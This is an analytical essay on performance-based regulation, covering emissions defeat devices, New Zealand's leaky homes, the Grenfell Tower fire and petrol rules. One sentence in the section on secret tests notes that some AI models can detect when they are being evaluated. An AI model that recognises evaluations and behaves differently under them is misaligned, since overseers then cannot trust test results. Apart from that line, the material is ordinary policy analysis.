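In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, the English judge Cockerill (2026) describes a trade-off that diesel engineers face. Hotter combustion burns fuel more completely but forms more nitrogen oxides, gases that harm health and contribute to smog. Injecting the fuel slightly later keeps the temperature down but wastes fuel. Once computers controlled the injection, an engine could switch between clean and economical running from one moment to the next.

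The EPA certified truck engines in a laboratory, on a 20-minute cycle called the Federal Test Procedure. The laboratory measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged them, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. The cycle simulated city driving, in which a truck keeps speeding up and slowing down, but on a motorway the same truck may hold a steady speed for hours. Software that delayed injection while the speed was changing, and advanced it after a period at steady speed, could therefore save fuel on the motorway without affecting the test result.

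*Regulating by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004) collects several signs that engines worked this way. In 1991 Mercedes-Benz presented data to EPA on a competitor's engine whose timing changed once it had run for longer than the test cycle. John Deere, another engine maker, found two engines that advanced their injection timing after a period of steady running and gained 16 per cent in fuel economy. EPA put the typical gain at 4 to 8 per cent.

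According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), seven manufacturers with 95 per cent of the American market had sold about 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted up to three times the limit on the highway. In 1998 alone, the excess came to more than 1.3 million tons of nitrogen oxides, as much as 65 million cars would have emitted. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the excess may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths. A congressional committee estimated as many as 5,600 deaths and up to $31 billion in health costs, according to Truckinginfo's *House Report Blasts EPA Over Truck Emissions*.

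Nearly the whole industry was involved, which suggests that competition played a part. Hauliers care about fuel use, so a manufacturer that kept its engines clean on the motorway would have been selling engines that burned more fuel than its rivals' did.

EPA says it discovered the problem in 1997, when it tested one company's engine. The committee's staff concluded that the agency had known since 1991, when a programmer told it that an engine maker had hired him to write defeat-device code. EPA denied this. Morriss and his co-authors side with the committee, but their research received funding from Caterpillar, one of the accused manufacturers. However, environmental groups and north-eastern states also wrote in letters in 1995 and 1996 that engines could behave differently outside the test. At the very least, outsiders knew about the gap in the test for years before EPA acted on it.

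The manufacturers denied breaking the law. They argued that the numerical limits applied only under test conditions, and Caterpillar had told EPA in 1978 that manufacturers had "no choice but to design engines to meet whatever test is prescribed". The manufacturers settled in October 1998 for $83.4 million in civil penalties, or about $64 per engine. Cleaner engines, recalls, new testing and other projects brought the total cost to more than $1 billion, or only about $800 per engine.

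### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen's software went further than adapting to a steady speed. It detected the emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The deception lasted nearly seven years and involved about 590,000 cars sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. On the road, cars with 2-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, and those with 3-litre engines up to nine times.

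Road tests of Volkswagens exposed the device, which regulators' own certification tests had missed. A small non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), paid university researchers to run the road tests. David Carder, who led the research team at West Virginia University, had belonged to a group that pioneered portable emissions testing as part of the truck settlement, according to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers' 1998 Battle With EPA*. Money from the truck scandal had therefore helped to develop the equipment that exposed Volkswagen. The company admitted the device to Californian engineers in September 2015, according to CARB's *Federal court approves $14.7 billion settlement in VW cheating case*.

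Volkswagen agreed to that $14.7 billion settlement over its 2-litre cars, a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and a $1.5 billion payment to resolve civil claims. These total $19 billion, or about $32,000 per car. Yet the cars did far less damage than the trucks. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that Volkswagen's excess US emissions up to that year would cause about 60 early deaths. The two death tolls come from different methods, but the gap between them is too large for that to matter much. Volkswagen's punishment reflected how blatant and easy to prove the deceit was more than how many people it harmed.

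Within a week of its public accusation, EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices. The screening seems to have been worthwhile. Courthouse News reports that follow-up tests on Ram pickup trucks led the government to accuse Cummins, one of the companies in the 1998 settlement, of installing defeat-device software in nearly a million trucks from 2013 to 2019.

### Where teaching to the test becomes fraud

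American and European law both ban defeat devices, but an engine has to adjust to its surroundings, and some adjustments increase pollution. In 1972, EPA staff noted that even a carburettor could count as a defeat device on a strict reading, since it changes the mixture of air and fuel as conditions change. They proposed to ask whether a control was meant to detect the test or to adapt to the engine's conditions, and to revise the test if cars polluted too much outside it.

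The question reached the High Court in London in a case brought by about 1.6 million owners of diesel cars. They alleged roughly 40 kinds of defeat device. About seven were said to recognise the test, as Volkswagen's had. Many of the others were settings that happened to work better in the test than elsewhere, such as "thermal windows", which reduce emissions control outside a certain range of temperatures. The owners' case, as Cockerill summarises it, nearly implied that every diesel car of the period was illegal, while some manufacturers' arguments would have allowed almost anything as long as the car passed.

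The High Court ruled for the manufacturers in July 2026. According to its summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and be intended to make the emissions controls work better when it senses that feature. Weaker control outside the test is not enough. ICCT (2019) uses a much broader definition, which includes any change that raises emissions in normal use outside the test, unless cold starts, safety or engine protection require it. A thermal window could easily be a defeat device under ICCT's definition but lawful under the court's.

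The court upheld only two of 38 allegations, according to Transport Topics' *Carmakers defeat most allegations in U.K. dieselgate case*. A broader definition of a defeat device would have covered more devices, including some in cars from every lead manufacturer, although most of the allegations would still have failed. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm acting for the owners, considers the ruling a significant departure from the law in much of Europe. If the ruling stands, a British regulator cannot rely on the ban to stop manufacturers from tuning cars to the test, and has to write a test that is harder to pass that way.

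### Repairing the test

The 1998 settlement did exactly that for trucks. Morriss and his co-authors describe the requirements that it added to the original 20-minute cycle.

| Requirement | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Original Federal Test Procedure | City driving, averaged over 20 minutes |
| European steady-state test | 13 fixed operating points, closer to motorway driving |
| Not-to-exceed limit | A wide range of operating conditions, at about 1.25 times the original limit |
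| Transient not-to-exceed limit | Short bursts, such as accelerating after a stop, from October 2002 |
| Smoke limit | Smoke and particles, so that makers could not cut nitrogen oxides by producing more soot |
| In-use testing | Engines already in service |

Until October 2002 each manufacturer also had a confidential list of the engine-control strategies it could use. Any strategy not on the list had to pass EPA's screen for defeat devices. EPA therefore had to approve methods one by one under a rule that had originally left the choice of method to the manufacturer.

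General Motors' chief engineer complained that an engine hauling a full load up a steep hill on a hot day would have to meet the same limits as one running nearly empty downhill on a cool day. Meeting the same limits in both conditions is a real engineering burden, but passing a test elsewhere does not reduce the pollution an engine emits on the hill.

Even these repairs left gaps. When a truck idles or crawls in traffic, its emissions controls can cool below the about 200°C they need to work, and nitrogen oxide emissions rise sharply. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* explains that the federal test did not include such conditions, and that states had been the first to introduce a "low-load cycle" to cover them. The rules are still in dispute. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) opposes changes that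 EPA proposed in July 2026. States and cities represented by the California Attorney General (2026) call EPA's case for changing the test procedures and compliance provisions flawed and poorly supported.

Coglianese and Nash conclude from this history that performance-based regulation may not be the simpler and cheaper option it sounds like. Once firms start to exploit what a single-number test leaves out, each fix to the test adds conditions, exceptions and paperwork. But a prescriptive rule for a computer-controlled engine would not have been simple either, because EPA would have had to specify the software and rewrite the specification whenever engines improved.

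### Safety caps and air bags

American regulators once required medicines and hazardous household products to come in containers that children could not easily open. Manufacturers complied, but many adults could not easily open the containers either. Some adults who got the cap off an aspirin bottle left it off, which put the aspirin within a child's reach. Regulators took years to adopt a standard that also tested whether adults could open the container.

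Researchers disagree about how much this mattered. The economist Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that safety caps had a "lulling effect", making parents less careful, and found no clear benefit for aspirin. In 1996 Gregory Rodgers, of the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated that caps on prescription drugs had cut the death rate from these drugs among children under five by about 45 per cent, preventing about 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. The two studied different products and outcomes, but Rodgers's estimate makes it hard to argue that open bottles cancelled out the gains overall.

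The early air-bag standard used a crash-test dummy the size of an average man. Manufacturers designed bags that inflated with enough force to protect a person of that size, and some of those bags killed children and small adults in otherwise minor crashes. Regulators later required tests with dummies of several sizes.

IIHS attributed about 290 deaths to frontal air bags between 1990 and 2008, most of them in vehicles made before 1998. The federal road safety agency estimated that frontal air bags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. Even allowing for the different periods, the bags saved far more people than they killed, so the crude standard was much better than having no air bags. But most of the deaths were probably avoidable. Adding a smaller dummy to the test would have cost little, and its omission had nothing to do with firms trying to evade the rule. A prescriptive rule that specified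 one powerful air bag for every car would have killed the same people.

### Why measured results improve at the expense of the rest

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell noticed a similar problem with social indicators. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) quotes Marilyn Strathern's popular version of Goodhart's observation: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

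A diesel engine with mechanical injection that ran cleanly in the laboratory had a good chance of running fairly cleanly on the road, because its hardware worked much the same way in both places. Electronic controls let manufacturers reduce emissions in the laboratory without reducing them on the road, so an accurate laboratory measurement became a poor guide to road emissions.

Targets can still be useful despite Goodhart's law. Air bags saved lives under a crude test because a bag that protects a dummy usually protects a person too. How much damage a target does depends on how easily a firm can improve the measure without improving the result.

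Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out a related problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose a factory engineer divides her time between cutting soot, which her employer can measure, and preventing leaks into the river, which it cannot. She spends *s* hours on soot and *r* hours on the river, and what the work costs her in effort depends only on the total, *s* + *r*. Her employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of *b* for each hour's worth of soot reduction. She therefore chooses her hours to maximise

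*b* × *s* − *c*(*s* + *r*),

where *c* is the cost of her effort. Moving an hour from the river to the soot leaves *c* unchanged and earns her another *b*. However small the bonus, she will spend no time on the river.

Suppose she is willing to work 40 hours for her salary alone and will divide them as her employer asks. Suppose also that the value of her work is *s* × *r*, because clean air is of little use to a town with poisoned water. If she spends 20 hours on each task, the value is 20 × 20 = 400. A bonus might get her to work 60 hours, but she would spend them all on soot, and the value would be 60 × 0 = 0. When one task is essential and nobody can measure it, it may be best not to offer a bonus for the other.

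The result only partly applies to regulation. An engineer may do a decent job without a bonus, out of professional pride or because she enjoys the work, but a competitive manufacturer is unlikely to spend millions on clean exhaust unless a rule requires it. Scrapping the emissions limit would not have given Americans cleaner trucks. Still, tightening a limit on something measurable can draw effort away from whatever the regulator does not measure, such as the river or the same engine's emissions on a motorway.

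### When does gaming pay?

Suppose that it costs a manufacturer $4 to remove a unit of pollution both in the test and on the road, but only $1 to remove it in the test alone. Gaming saves $3 a unit. If the regulator detects it with probability *q* and imposes a fine of *F* per unit, a manufacturer that cares only about money will do the real work when

*q* × *F* > 3.

The fine therefore has to exceed 3/*q*.

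| Chance of detection | Fine per unit must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $3 |
| 50% | $6 |
| 25% | $12 |
| 10% | $30 |
| 5% | $60 |
| 1% | $300 |

To deter cheating, a regulator that catches one offender in ten has to fine it ten times what it saved, or $30 for a saving of $3. If detection takes seven years and the firm discounts future costs at 5 per cent a year, the fine has to rise to about $42. If the offender also has to make repairs costing $4, the fine needed without any delay falls from $30 to $26.

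Regulators cannot always rely on very large fines, because companies can go bankrupt and courts may refuse to impose a penalty that looks out of proportion to the offence. If a manufacturer can pay at most $20 a unit, no fine will deter it unless the chance of detection exceeds 15 per cent. Regulators can also reduce what gaming saves. If extra test conditions raise the cost of passing without real abatement from $1 to $3, gaming saves only $1, and a fine of just over $10 is enough to deter it at a 10 per cent chance of detection. The added truck tests reduced what gaming saved, and on-road checks raised the chance of detection.

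The $64 civil penalty per truck engine looks very small by this standard. If a truck burned $20,000 of fuel a year, even a 4 per cent saving would be worth $800 annually. The haulier would receive that money, but the saving would make the engine easier to sell. Volkswagen's $32,000 per car would have been a strong deterrent if its managers had expected it, but they had the truck settlement to go by and may well have expected much less.

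The calculation leaves out shame, prison and the many engineers who would refuse to write the software. It also assumes that gaming is illegal. A firm that lawfully teaches to the test faces no fine, so the only remedy is a better test.

### Secret and random tests

If manufacturers design for the test, a regulator might keep the test secret or choose it at random. Whether this works depends on the penalty. Suppose an engine runs under ten conditions, and making it run cleanly costs $4 per condition. The regulator can check only two conditions, and it fines the manufacturer for each check the engine fails.

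If the regulator announces the two conditions, any fine above $4 gets the manufacturer to clean up those two and ignore the other eight. If it picks two at random after the engine is built, each condition has a 20 per cent chance of being checked. A fine above $20 then makes it worth cleaning up all ten, but with a fine of $10 the expected penalty for each condition is only $2, so the manufacturer cleans up none. The published test is therefore better when the fine is between $4 and $20, and the random test is better above that. Edward Lazear made a similar argument about schools and police patrols in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). Weak incentives work best when people know where they apply, but strong ones can influence more of what people do if they don't know what will be checked.

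A secret test also has to stay secret. Manheim notes that secrecy wears off as people see who is rewarded and infer what the regulator measures, and that officials may leak the details if their own success depends on the results. Secrecy therefore suits a test that the regulator uses once and then replaces, as schools do with examination papers. The product must also be unable to recognise the test. Volkswagen's cars could recognise a laboratory. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* reports that a team including researchers at the university found the code Volkswagen used, and that one of them, Kirill Levchenko, concluded that testing cars on laboratory rollers is "just not enough anymore". Some AI models can now also detect when they are being evaluated.

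Secrecy makes regulation less predictable for firms. A manufacturer needs years to design an engine, and the 1990 amendments to the American Clean Air Act promised truck-engine makers at least four years' notice of a revised standard and three model years of stability. That promise is of little use if the requirement itself is secret. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, objects to the truck settlement on similar grounds, saying that the manufacturers had met EPA's dictates but not its "unwritten aim". Choosing the measure after seeing the results is worse, because officials could pick one that helps firms they like or ruins firms they dislike.

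Random checks within published limits avoid much of this unfairness. The not-to-exceed limit for trucks covered a range of conditions that manufacturers knew in advance, and an inspector could check any point in that range without warning. Two equally dirty engines may still get different results if the inspector happens to check only one of them at its worst point. Testing each engine at more points makes this less likely but costs more.

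## Who answers when a rule names only the result?

Volkswagen designed its cars, built them and put them through the emissions test, and it could still pay billions when its cheating was discovered. Few products have a single maker so easy to find and so able to pay. An outside wall may involve an architect, a builder, several subcontractors, the manufacturers of a dozen products and an inspector, and it may take ten years to fail.

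Suppose the law requires only that walls keep out damaging damp. An architect proposes a new kind of wall, and an inspector has to judge whether it will work. The inspector has no list of approved walls to compare it with, so relies on a brochure from the cladding's manufacturer and issues a certificate. The builder then switches to a cheaper sealant, and nobody records the change. Eight years later the owner finds rot. The architect blames the sealant, the builder blames the drawings, the manufacturer says the builder fitted the cladding wrongly, and the inspector says the brochure was misleading. By then the builder's company may no longer exist.

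When a wall fails, everyone can see the failure but not whose mistake caused it. A prescriptive rule makes blame easier to assign. If it requires a 20-millimetre gap behind the cladding, an investigator can open the wall and measure the gap. But if the gap is there and the wall has rotted anyway, everybody may have complied, and the owner may have nobody to sue.

### New Zealand's leaky homes

May recounts that a 1986 review of New Zealand's building rules found a "multi-leveled, disparate and inefficient" system that left builders little room for cheaper methods. Parliament replaced it with the Building Act 1991, and a performance-based code came into force on 1 January 1993. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that builders could still follow officially approved methods, but could also use "alternative solutions" if comparisons, tests or expert advice showed that these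 would meet the code. The reform followed industry complaints about heavy-handed rules dating from the late 1970s, and Britain, Japan and Australia made similar reforms at around the same time.

The Act also let owners use a private certifier instead of the council, and the council had to accept the private certifier's certificate. A new national body, the Building Industry Authority, approved the certifiers and had to work out how to verify compliance. The Act did not specify any inspections during construction. It also gave owners no specific legal protection against defects, because the government wanted citizens to depend less on the state.

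Soon afterwards, from the mid-1990s, developers in the big cities began building Mediterranean-style houses with balconies and no eaves, which fitted more floor space onto expensive land. They covered the timber frames with a continuous layer of fibre cement, stucco or plastered polystyrene, often with no drainage gap behind it. From 1995 the timber was often untreated too.

New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind often drives its heavy rain into cracks and joints. Eaves would have kept some of that rain off the walls, a gap behind the cladding would have let water that got in drain away, and treated timber would have resisted rot for longer. Without them, water that got past a badly sealed joint stayed inside the wall and rotted the frame.

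Inspectors could not easily have foreseen this. The Hunn report, a 2002 official investigation, criticised the certification system for products such as cladding and found no approved methods for dealing with weathertightness. Inspectors therefore approved cladding without good evidence that it would keep out New Zealand's rain. According to May, neither councils nor private certifiers could judge the new systems, and later findings suggested that the certifiers were badly trained and inadequately vetted. A developer could choose a district with a lenient council and then choose between that council and a private certifier, and May calls the result a race to the bottom.

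### Who paid for the repairs

Early reports suggested that up to 18,000 homes leaked. In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) put the number between 22,000 and 89,000, with a consensus forecast of 42,000. Repairing those 42,000 homes would cost NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices, including legal and other transaction costs, or about $269,000 per home. The total was about 6 per cent of the country's annual output.

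Several large building firms in Auckland went into receivership. Insurers stopped covering private certifiers, who could not legally work without insurance, and the second-largest certifying firm in Auckland was among those that had to stop work. This left councils to cover the missing shares of damages, under a rule called joint and several liability. Suppose a court finds a builder 60 per cent responsible for $200,000 of damage, a designer 20 per cent and the council 20 per cent. If all three can pay, the council owes $40,000. If the builder has gone into liquidation and nobody can find the designer, the council owes the full $200,000. Councils were often the "last person standing", in Layton's words, because they could raise money from local taxpayers.

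In March 2010 the Court of Appeal confirmed that councils owed owners a duty of care to make sure buildings were habitable. No court had held the Building Industry Authority liable, although the Authority had approved the certifiers. The government then offered a settlement in which the Crown and any participating council would each pay 25 per cent of approved repair costs, and the owner would give up the right to sue either.

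For a $200,000 repair, the owner received $100,000. If the owner expected a lawsuit to cost $40,000, suing would have been worth more on average only with a better than 70 per cent chance of winning the full amount. Many owners could reasonably accept the offer, but it left them to pay half the cost of a defect they had not caused, unless they could recover something from a builder or designer. National taxpayers paid another quarter. Layton warns that firms and councils will take more risks if they come to expect such rescues.

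Layton also argues that $11.3 billion is not the net cost of the reform. The figure comes to $5.6 billion in 1991 building prices, and an economist would discount it further because the repairs came years later. Some houses would also have leaked under the old rules, and the new rules presumably saved money on houses that stayed dry. Layton thinks it is "not totally inconceivable" that the reform did more good than harm. That is possible, but only if the savings were very large, and PwC was not asked to estimate them.

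### Was the rule at fault, or the system around it?

*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports that many people see New Zealand's leaky homes as a "canonical example of how not to implement performance-based regulation". May mostly blames the particular system New Zealand built around its code. Homes in Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar cladding problems under more prescriptive rules. Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until Canada had updated its code. In the United States, owners sued manufacturers and code-writers tightened the requirements. May concludes that leaks would probably have appeared in New Zealand under the old rules too, but that somebody would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis. Both official inquiries favoured keeping the performance-based approach.

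The Canadian comparison supports only part of this argument. British Columbia had its own leaky-building crisis under prescriptive rules, with damage commonly put at about C$4 billion across some 31,000 homes. The rules let leaky walls through and did not ensure that anyone caught the problem early.

The evidence on timber supports May more clearly. A national timber standard revised in 1995 allowed untreated pine that had been dried in a kiln, so the vague code was not the only reason builders started using untreated frames. The standard contained a technical mistake about materials, and a prescriptive code could just as easily have contained it.

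In The Regulatory Review, Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese trace the crisis to the standard itself. They say it covered durability and stability but not weatherproofing, so builders could comply with materials that did not resist rain. This overstates the gap, since the 1992 code had a clause on external moisture. The Hunn report criticized the code for lacking detail about moisture and an objective about providing shelter. A builder who read the code would have known that walls had to keep water out, but not how anyone would decide in advance whether a given wall did.

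That uncertainty makes it hard to separate the effects of the rule from those of the system around it. A general requirement works only if someone competent judges each new design, and New Zealand adopted the requirement while cutting back on those checks. May thinks better checking was feasible but the government did not want to pay for it. If so, the money saved on inspection was not a saving from performance-based regulation. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, finds similar shortfalls in accountability in fire, food and nuclear safety, and warns that they can lead to subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

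The inspectors also had little experience to learn from. A risk has odds that people can estimate from experience, as insurers do with house fires. Nobody had experience of these walls in this climate, so nobody knew the odds that they would fail. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* calls this uncertainty rather than risk, and argues that neither insurance nor lawsuits could identify and price the main causes of the failures. Councils were also slow to pass on what they found out, so inspectors in one district learned little from leaks in another.

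New Zealand's response suggests that both sides have a point. According to Mumford's thesis, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the system that replaced the failed one in 2004 was still performance-based but more conservative. Councils now need accreditation to approve buildings. Private firms may apply too, but when Layton wrote, 69 councils had accreditation and no private firm did. The law still set the required result, but officials wrote more detailed approved methods for achieving it, including drainage gaps for walls at higher risk.

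The change did not settle who was responsible. A government review in 2009 found that many designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job, while builders thought it was the council's.

### The fire at Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a public housing block in west London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. Contractors had recently covered the tower with new insulation and cladding panels made of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The public inquiry's final report in 2024 attributed the fire to decades of government failure, slapdash construction and dishonest manufacturers, according to Building's *Construction's day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry*.

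Requirement B4(1) of the Building Regulations stated a result: external walls had to "adequately resist the spread of fire over the walls", taking account of the building's height, use and position. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the tower's walls did not meet the requirement.

Few people in the industry worked from that sentence. They used Approved Document B, the government's guidance on how to comply, which recommended a rating called Class 0 for the outer surface of a tall building's walls. Laboratories award Class 0 based on small-scale tests of how a surface burns, which show little about how a whole wall of plastic-cored panels will behave. In a large-scale test for the government in 2001, a wall with such panels burned fiercely. Officials did not publish the result or tighten the guidance.

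Grenfell is therefore hard to blame on performance-based rules. The legal requirement was sound, if vague, and the walls plainly breached it. The trouble was partly that designers treated the guidance as a prescriptive rule, and partly that the guidance used a poor proxy.

### What the manufacturers did with their tests

The Inquiry found that manufacturers had manipulated tests and misled buyers. Arconic, which made the panels, sold them to be either riveted flat to the wall or folded into trays called cassettes and hung, as they were at Grenfell. In tests in 2004 the cassettes burned far more dangerously than the riveted panels. The Inquiry found that Arconic did not give the cassette result to the British Board of Agrément, a private certification body. The Board's 2008 certificate treated the panel as equivalent to Class 0 without distinguishing the two forms. Arconic denies misleading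 anyone.

Arconic sold flat sheets, which other firms cut and shaped, but the tests and the certificate covered only finished panels. The Inquiry saw no evidence that anybody had tested the sheets to British or European standards as they left the factory.

Celotex made most of the insulation. Its product failed a large-scale wall test early in 2014 and passed another that May, after the company added fire-resistant boards at critical points in the wall. Celotex then sold the insulation without disclosing the boards. The Inquiry called this dishonest and found the testing laboratory complicit. Kingspan's insulation covered a small part of the tower. For years, the company had relied on a 2005 test of one particular wall to sell its product for many others, even after changing the product.

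In *Compliance, Criminality, and Climate Change Policy in the Grenfell Tower Fire*, the legal academic David Campbell objects to the severity of these findings. He argues that the Inquiry did not distinguish clearly enough between kinds of non-compliance, and that this weakens the public case for the most serious criminal charges. The distinction matters, because hiding fire-resistant boards in a test wall is much closer to Volkswagen's software than claiming that an honest result for one wall also covers others. But either would have misled a designer who wanted to know how the wall would burn.

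### Everyone thought somebody else had checked

The tower's refurbishment involved a client, an architect, a fire engineer, a main contractor and a specialist cladding firm. The Inquiry found that everyone involved in choosing the wall's materials thought someone else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe. The council's building control department was supposed to check the design against the regulations, but it approved the finished work in 2016 without establishing that the walls complied.

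In England at the time, as in New Zealand, a developer could choose either the council or a private firm to check building work. The Inquiry criticised the conflict of interest this created for private inspectors, who depended for their income on the developers they were checking. But at Grenfell the council did the checking itself, so using a public inspector does not guarantee a good check either. Inspectors also need time, expertise and a willingness to refuse approval.

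Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer and former chair of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, led a separate review for the government. *Building a Safer Future* (Hackitt, 2018) describes the same "race to the bottom" that May had found in New Zealand. The regulations placed responsibility on "the person carrying out the work", which means little on a site with layers of subcontractors. The review's map of the regulatory system shows that builders did not have to follow the plans they had submitted, and that enforcement powers lasted at most two years after completion. Where regulators did enforce the rules, the penalties were too small to deter anyone.

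### Why England kept the result and named the people

After the fire, an expert group of the Royal Institute of British Architects wanted a simple prescriptive rule banning flammable cladding. Hackitt did not recommend a ban in her review, as the law firm Walker Morris noted, and argued for keeping rules that state outcomes.

Hackitt mainly argues that people who follow detailed instructions stop taking responsibility for their decisions. A designer who can point to a table in the guidance has no need to ask whether the whole wall is safe. Designers also need to consider each tall building as a whole, because a change made for warmth may affect how fire spreads. Guidance is slow to cover new materials, which leaves gaps for firms to exploit.

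These are good reasons not to rely on instructions alone, but they don't rule out a ban. A designer can think carefully about the whole building and still be forbidden to clad it in plastic. The government announced a consultation on a ban the day Hackitt's report came out, and by the end of 2018 it had prohibited combustible materials in the outside walls of new residential blocks over 18 metres tall.

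Hackitt based her answer to the accountability problem on the rules that protect construction workers. Those rules have assigned duties to named roles since 1994, and deaths and injuries on building sites have fallen over that period, though other changes may have contributed. Hackitt proposed making the same roles responsible for the safety of the building's future residents. Parliament adopted much of this in the Building Safety Act 2022.

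| Weakness | Hackitt's proposal | England by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody clearly responsible for compliance | Duties for the client, principal designer and principal contractor | In force for building work generally since October 2023 |
| Developers could choose who checked them | A joint public authority for blocks of ten or more storeys | A national regulator for residential blocks of at least 18 metres or seven storeys |
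| Work began without firm approval | "Gateways" at planning, before construction and before occupation | In force for those taller blocks |
| Poor records of what was built | A digital "golden thread" of information for the building's whole life | In force for those taller blocks |
| Opaque product tests | Clearer labelling, tracing and testing of products | Reforms still under consideration |

Checking buildings properly takes time. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) describes changes to how the new Building Safety Regulator handles applications for new buildings. Approvals rose by 28 per cent, and the average wait fell by 15 weeks from June 2025. A drop that large means the system had been very slow, and developers will press for lighter checks if delays return.

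The Inquiry wanted a single construction regulator that would also certify products. The UK government accepts the idea of a single regulator, and moved the Building Safety Regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive in 2026 as a step towards it. The Scottish Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* (2026) gives September 2028 as the target date. But in its *Progress report September 2026* (2026), the UK government refuses to let the new regulator certify products, because that would create a conflict of interest. A regulator that had certified a dangerous panel might be reluctant to condemn it. But private certifiers also have a conflict, since manufacturers pay them. The government proposes to license them and supervise them more closely, which may help if the supervisor can see failed tests as well as passes. The Inquiry recommended that manufacturers give the regulator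 a product's full testing history, but ministers have not yet decided how to do this.

Existing buildings are taking longer to fix. By September 2026 the UK government had completed 30 of the Inquiry's 61 outstanding recommendations, and it expects to finish the rest by the end of 2029. At the end of July it was monitoring 4,697 residential buildings over 11 metres tall with unsafe cladding. Owners had finished repairs on only 39 per cent of them, nine years after the fire. A bill introduced in October would create criminal penalties for people who obstruct repairs, according to Law360's *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs*. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist* expect some of the biggest practical causes of delay to remain.

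### Making sure that somebody can answer

Both countries' experience suggests that a rule stating only a result needs a named duty-holder, a particular person or firm that must show the result will be met and answer for it if it isn't. The duty-holder has to be named before work starts, because once a wall has failed, everyone who worked on it has a reason to play down their own part.

A named firm also has to be able to pay. Suppose a builder can save $10,000 by leaving out a drainage gap, but doing so creates a 30 per cent chance of rot that costs $200,000 to repair. The expected damage is $60,000, so a builder who expected to pay for it would fit the gap. But if the company has a 90 per cent chance of closing before the rot appears, its expected bill is only $6,000, and it saves money by leaving the gap out. Compulsory insurance can help if insurers stay in the market. New Zealand's certifiers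 had to carry insurance, but it became unavailable just as the claims arrived.

Independent checking matters most where buyers cannot judge quality for themselves. The checker shouldn't depend on future work from the firm it checks, a problem that proposals for private verifiers of AI also face. It must also be able to see unfavourable results. At Grenfell, even a competent and honest inspector would not have learned about the cassette test from the panel's certificate alone.

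Finally, the records and the right to sue have to last until the harm appears. New Zealand bars most claims about building work after ten years, which is too short for some slow leaks. England has extended its time limit for claims that a home was unfit to live in, to 30 years for homes finished before June 2022 and 15 years for later ones. An owner who sues after 20 years will still need to prove who chose the cladding and what the tests showed. If only the builder kept the records, they may have disappeared along with the company, so somebody who will still be there, such as the building's owner or the regulator, needs a copy from the start.

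## Have performance-based rules done better or worse than the alternatives?

New Zealand's leaky homes and Volkswagen's diesel cars became famous because they went wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often performance-based rules fail or whether another kind of rule would have done better. Finding that out requires comparing outcomes under different rules. In the early 2000s, Coglianese and Nash found no systematic study that did this, but economists have since published a few. The closest to a direct comparison is about petrol.

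### Two ways to clean up petrol

Ground-level ozone damages lungs and crops. It forms in the air when nitrogen oxides react with volatile organic compounds (VOCs), the vapours that escape from petrol, solvents and trees. American regulators wrote two quite different rules to reduce ozone by limiting the VOCs from petrol.

The federal rule was performance-based. From 1989 it limited how readily summer petrol could evaporate, and from 1995 the areas with the worst ozone had to use "reformulated" petrol that cut emissions of volatile organic compounds (VOCs) by 15 per cent. Refiners could choose which compounds to remove. California's rule, which took effect in 1996, set a tighter limit on total VOCs and also limited the compounds most likely to form ozone.

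In *Clearing the Air*, Auffhammer and Kellogg (2011) compared places where the rules took effect at different times. Their main method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in ozone where no new rule began from the change over the same period where one did. If ozone fell by 10 per cent in the regulated counties and by 6 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect of the rule is a fall of 4 percentage points. The method assumes that ozone would have changed equally in both groups without the new rule. As a check, they also looked for a sudden drop in ozone at each monitoring station when the new petrol arrived, because every car on the road burns new petrol almost at once, whereas other influences on ozone, such as the replacement of old cars, work slowly.

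On average, the federal rules had no measurable effect on ozone, but California's petrol rule reduced it by 16 per cent in the Los Angeles–San Diego area, where the state's air was worst. In an article for the magazine Resources, Auffhammer and Kellogg put the cost of the flexible federal standard at 1 to 1.5 cents a gallon and California's at 8 to 11 cents. The federal standard still cost drivers outside California more than $500 million a year in total. By a rough calculation, the lives that California's rule saved were worth more than its cost.

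### Why refiners removed butane

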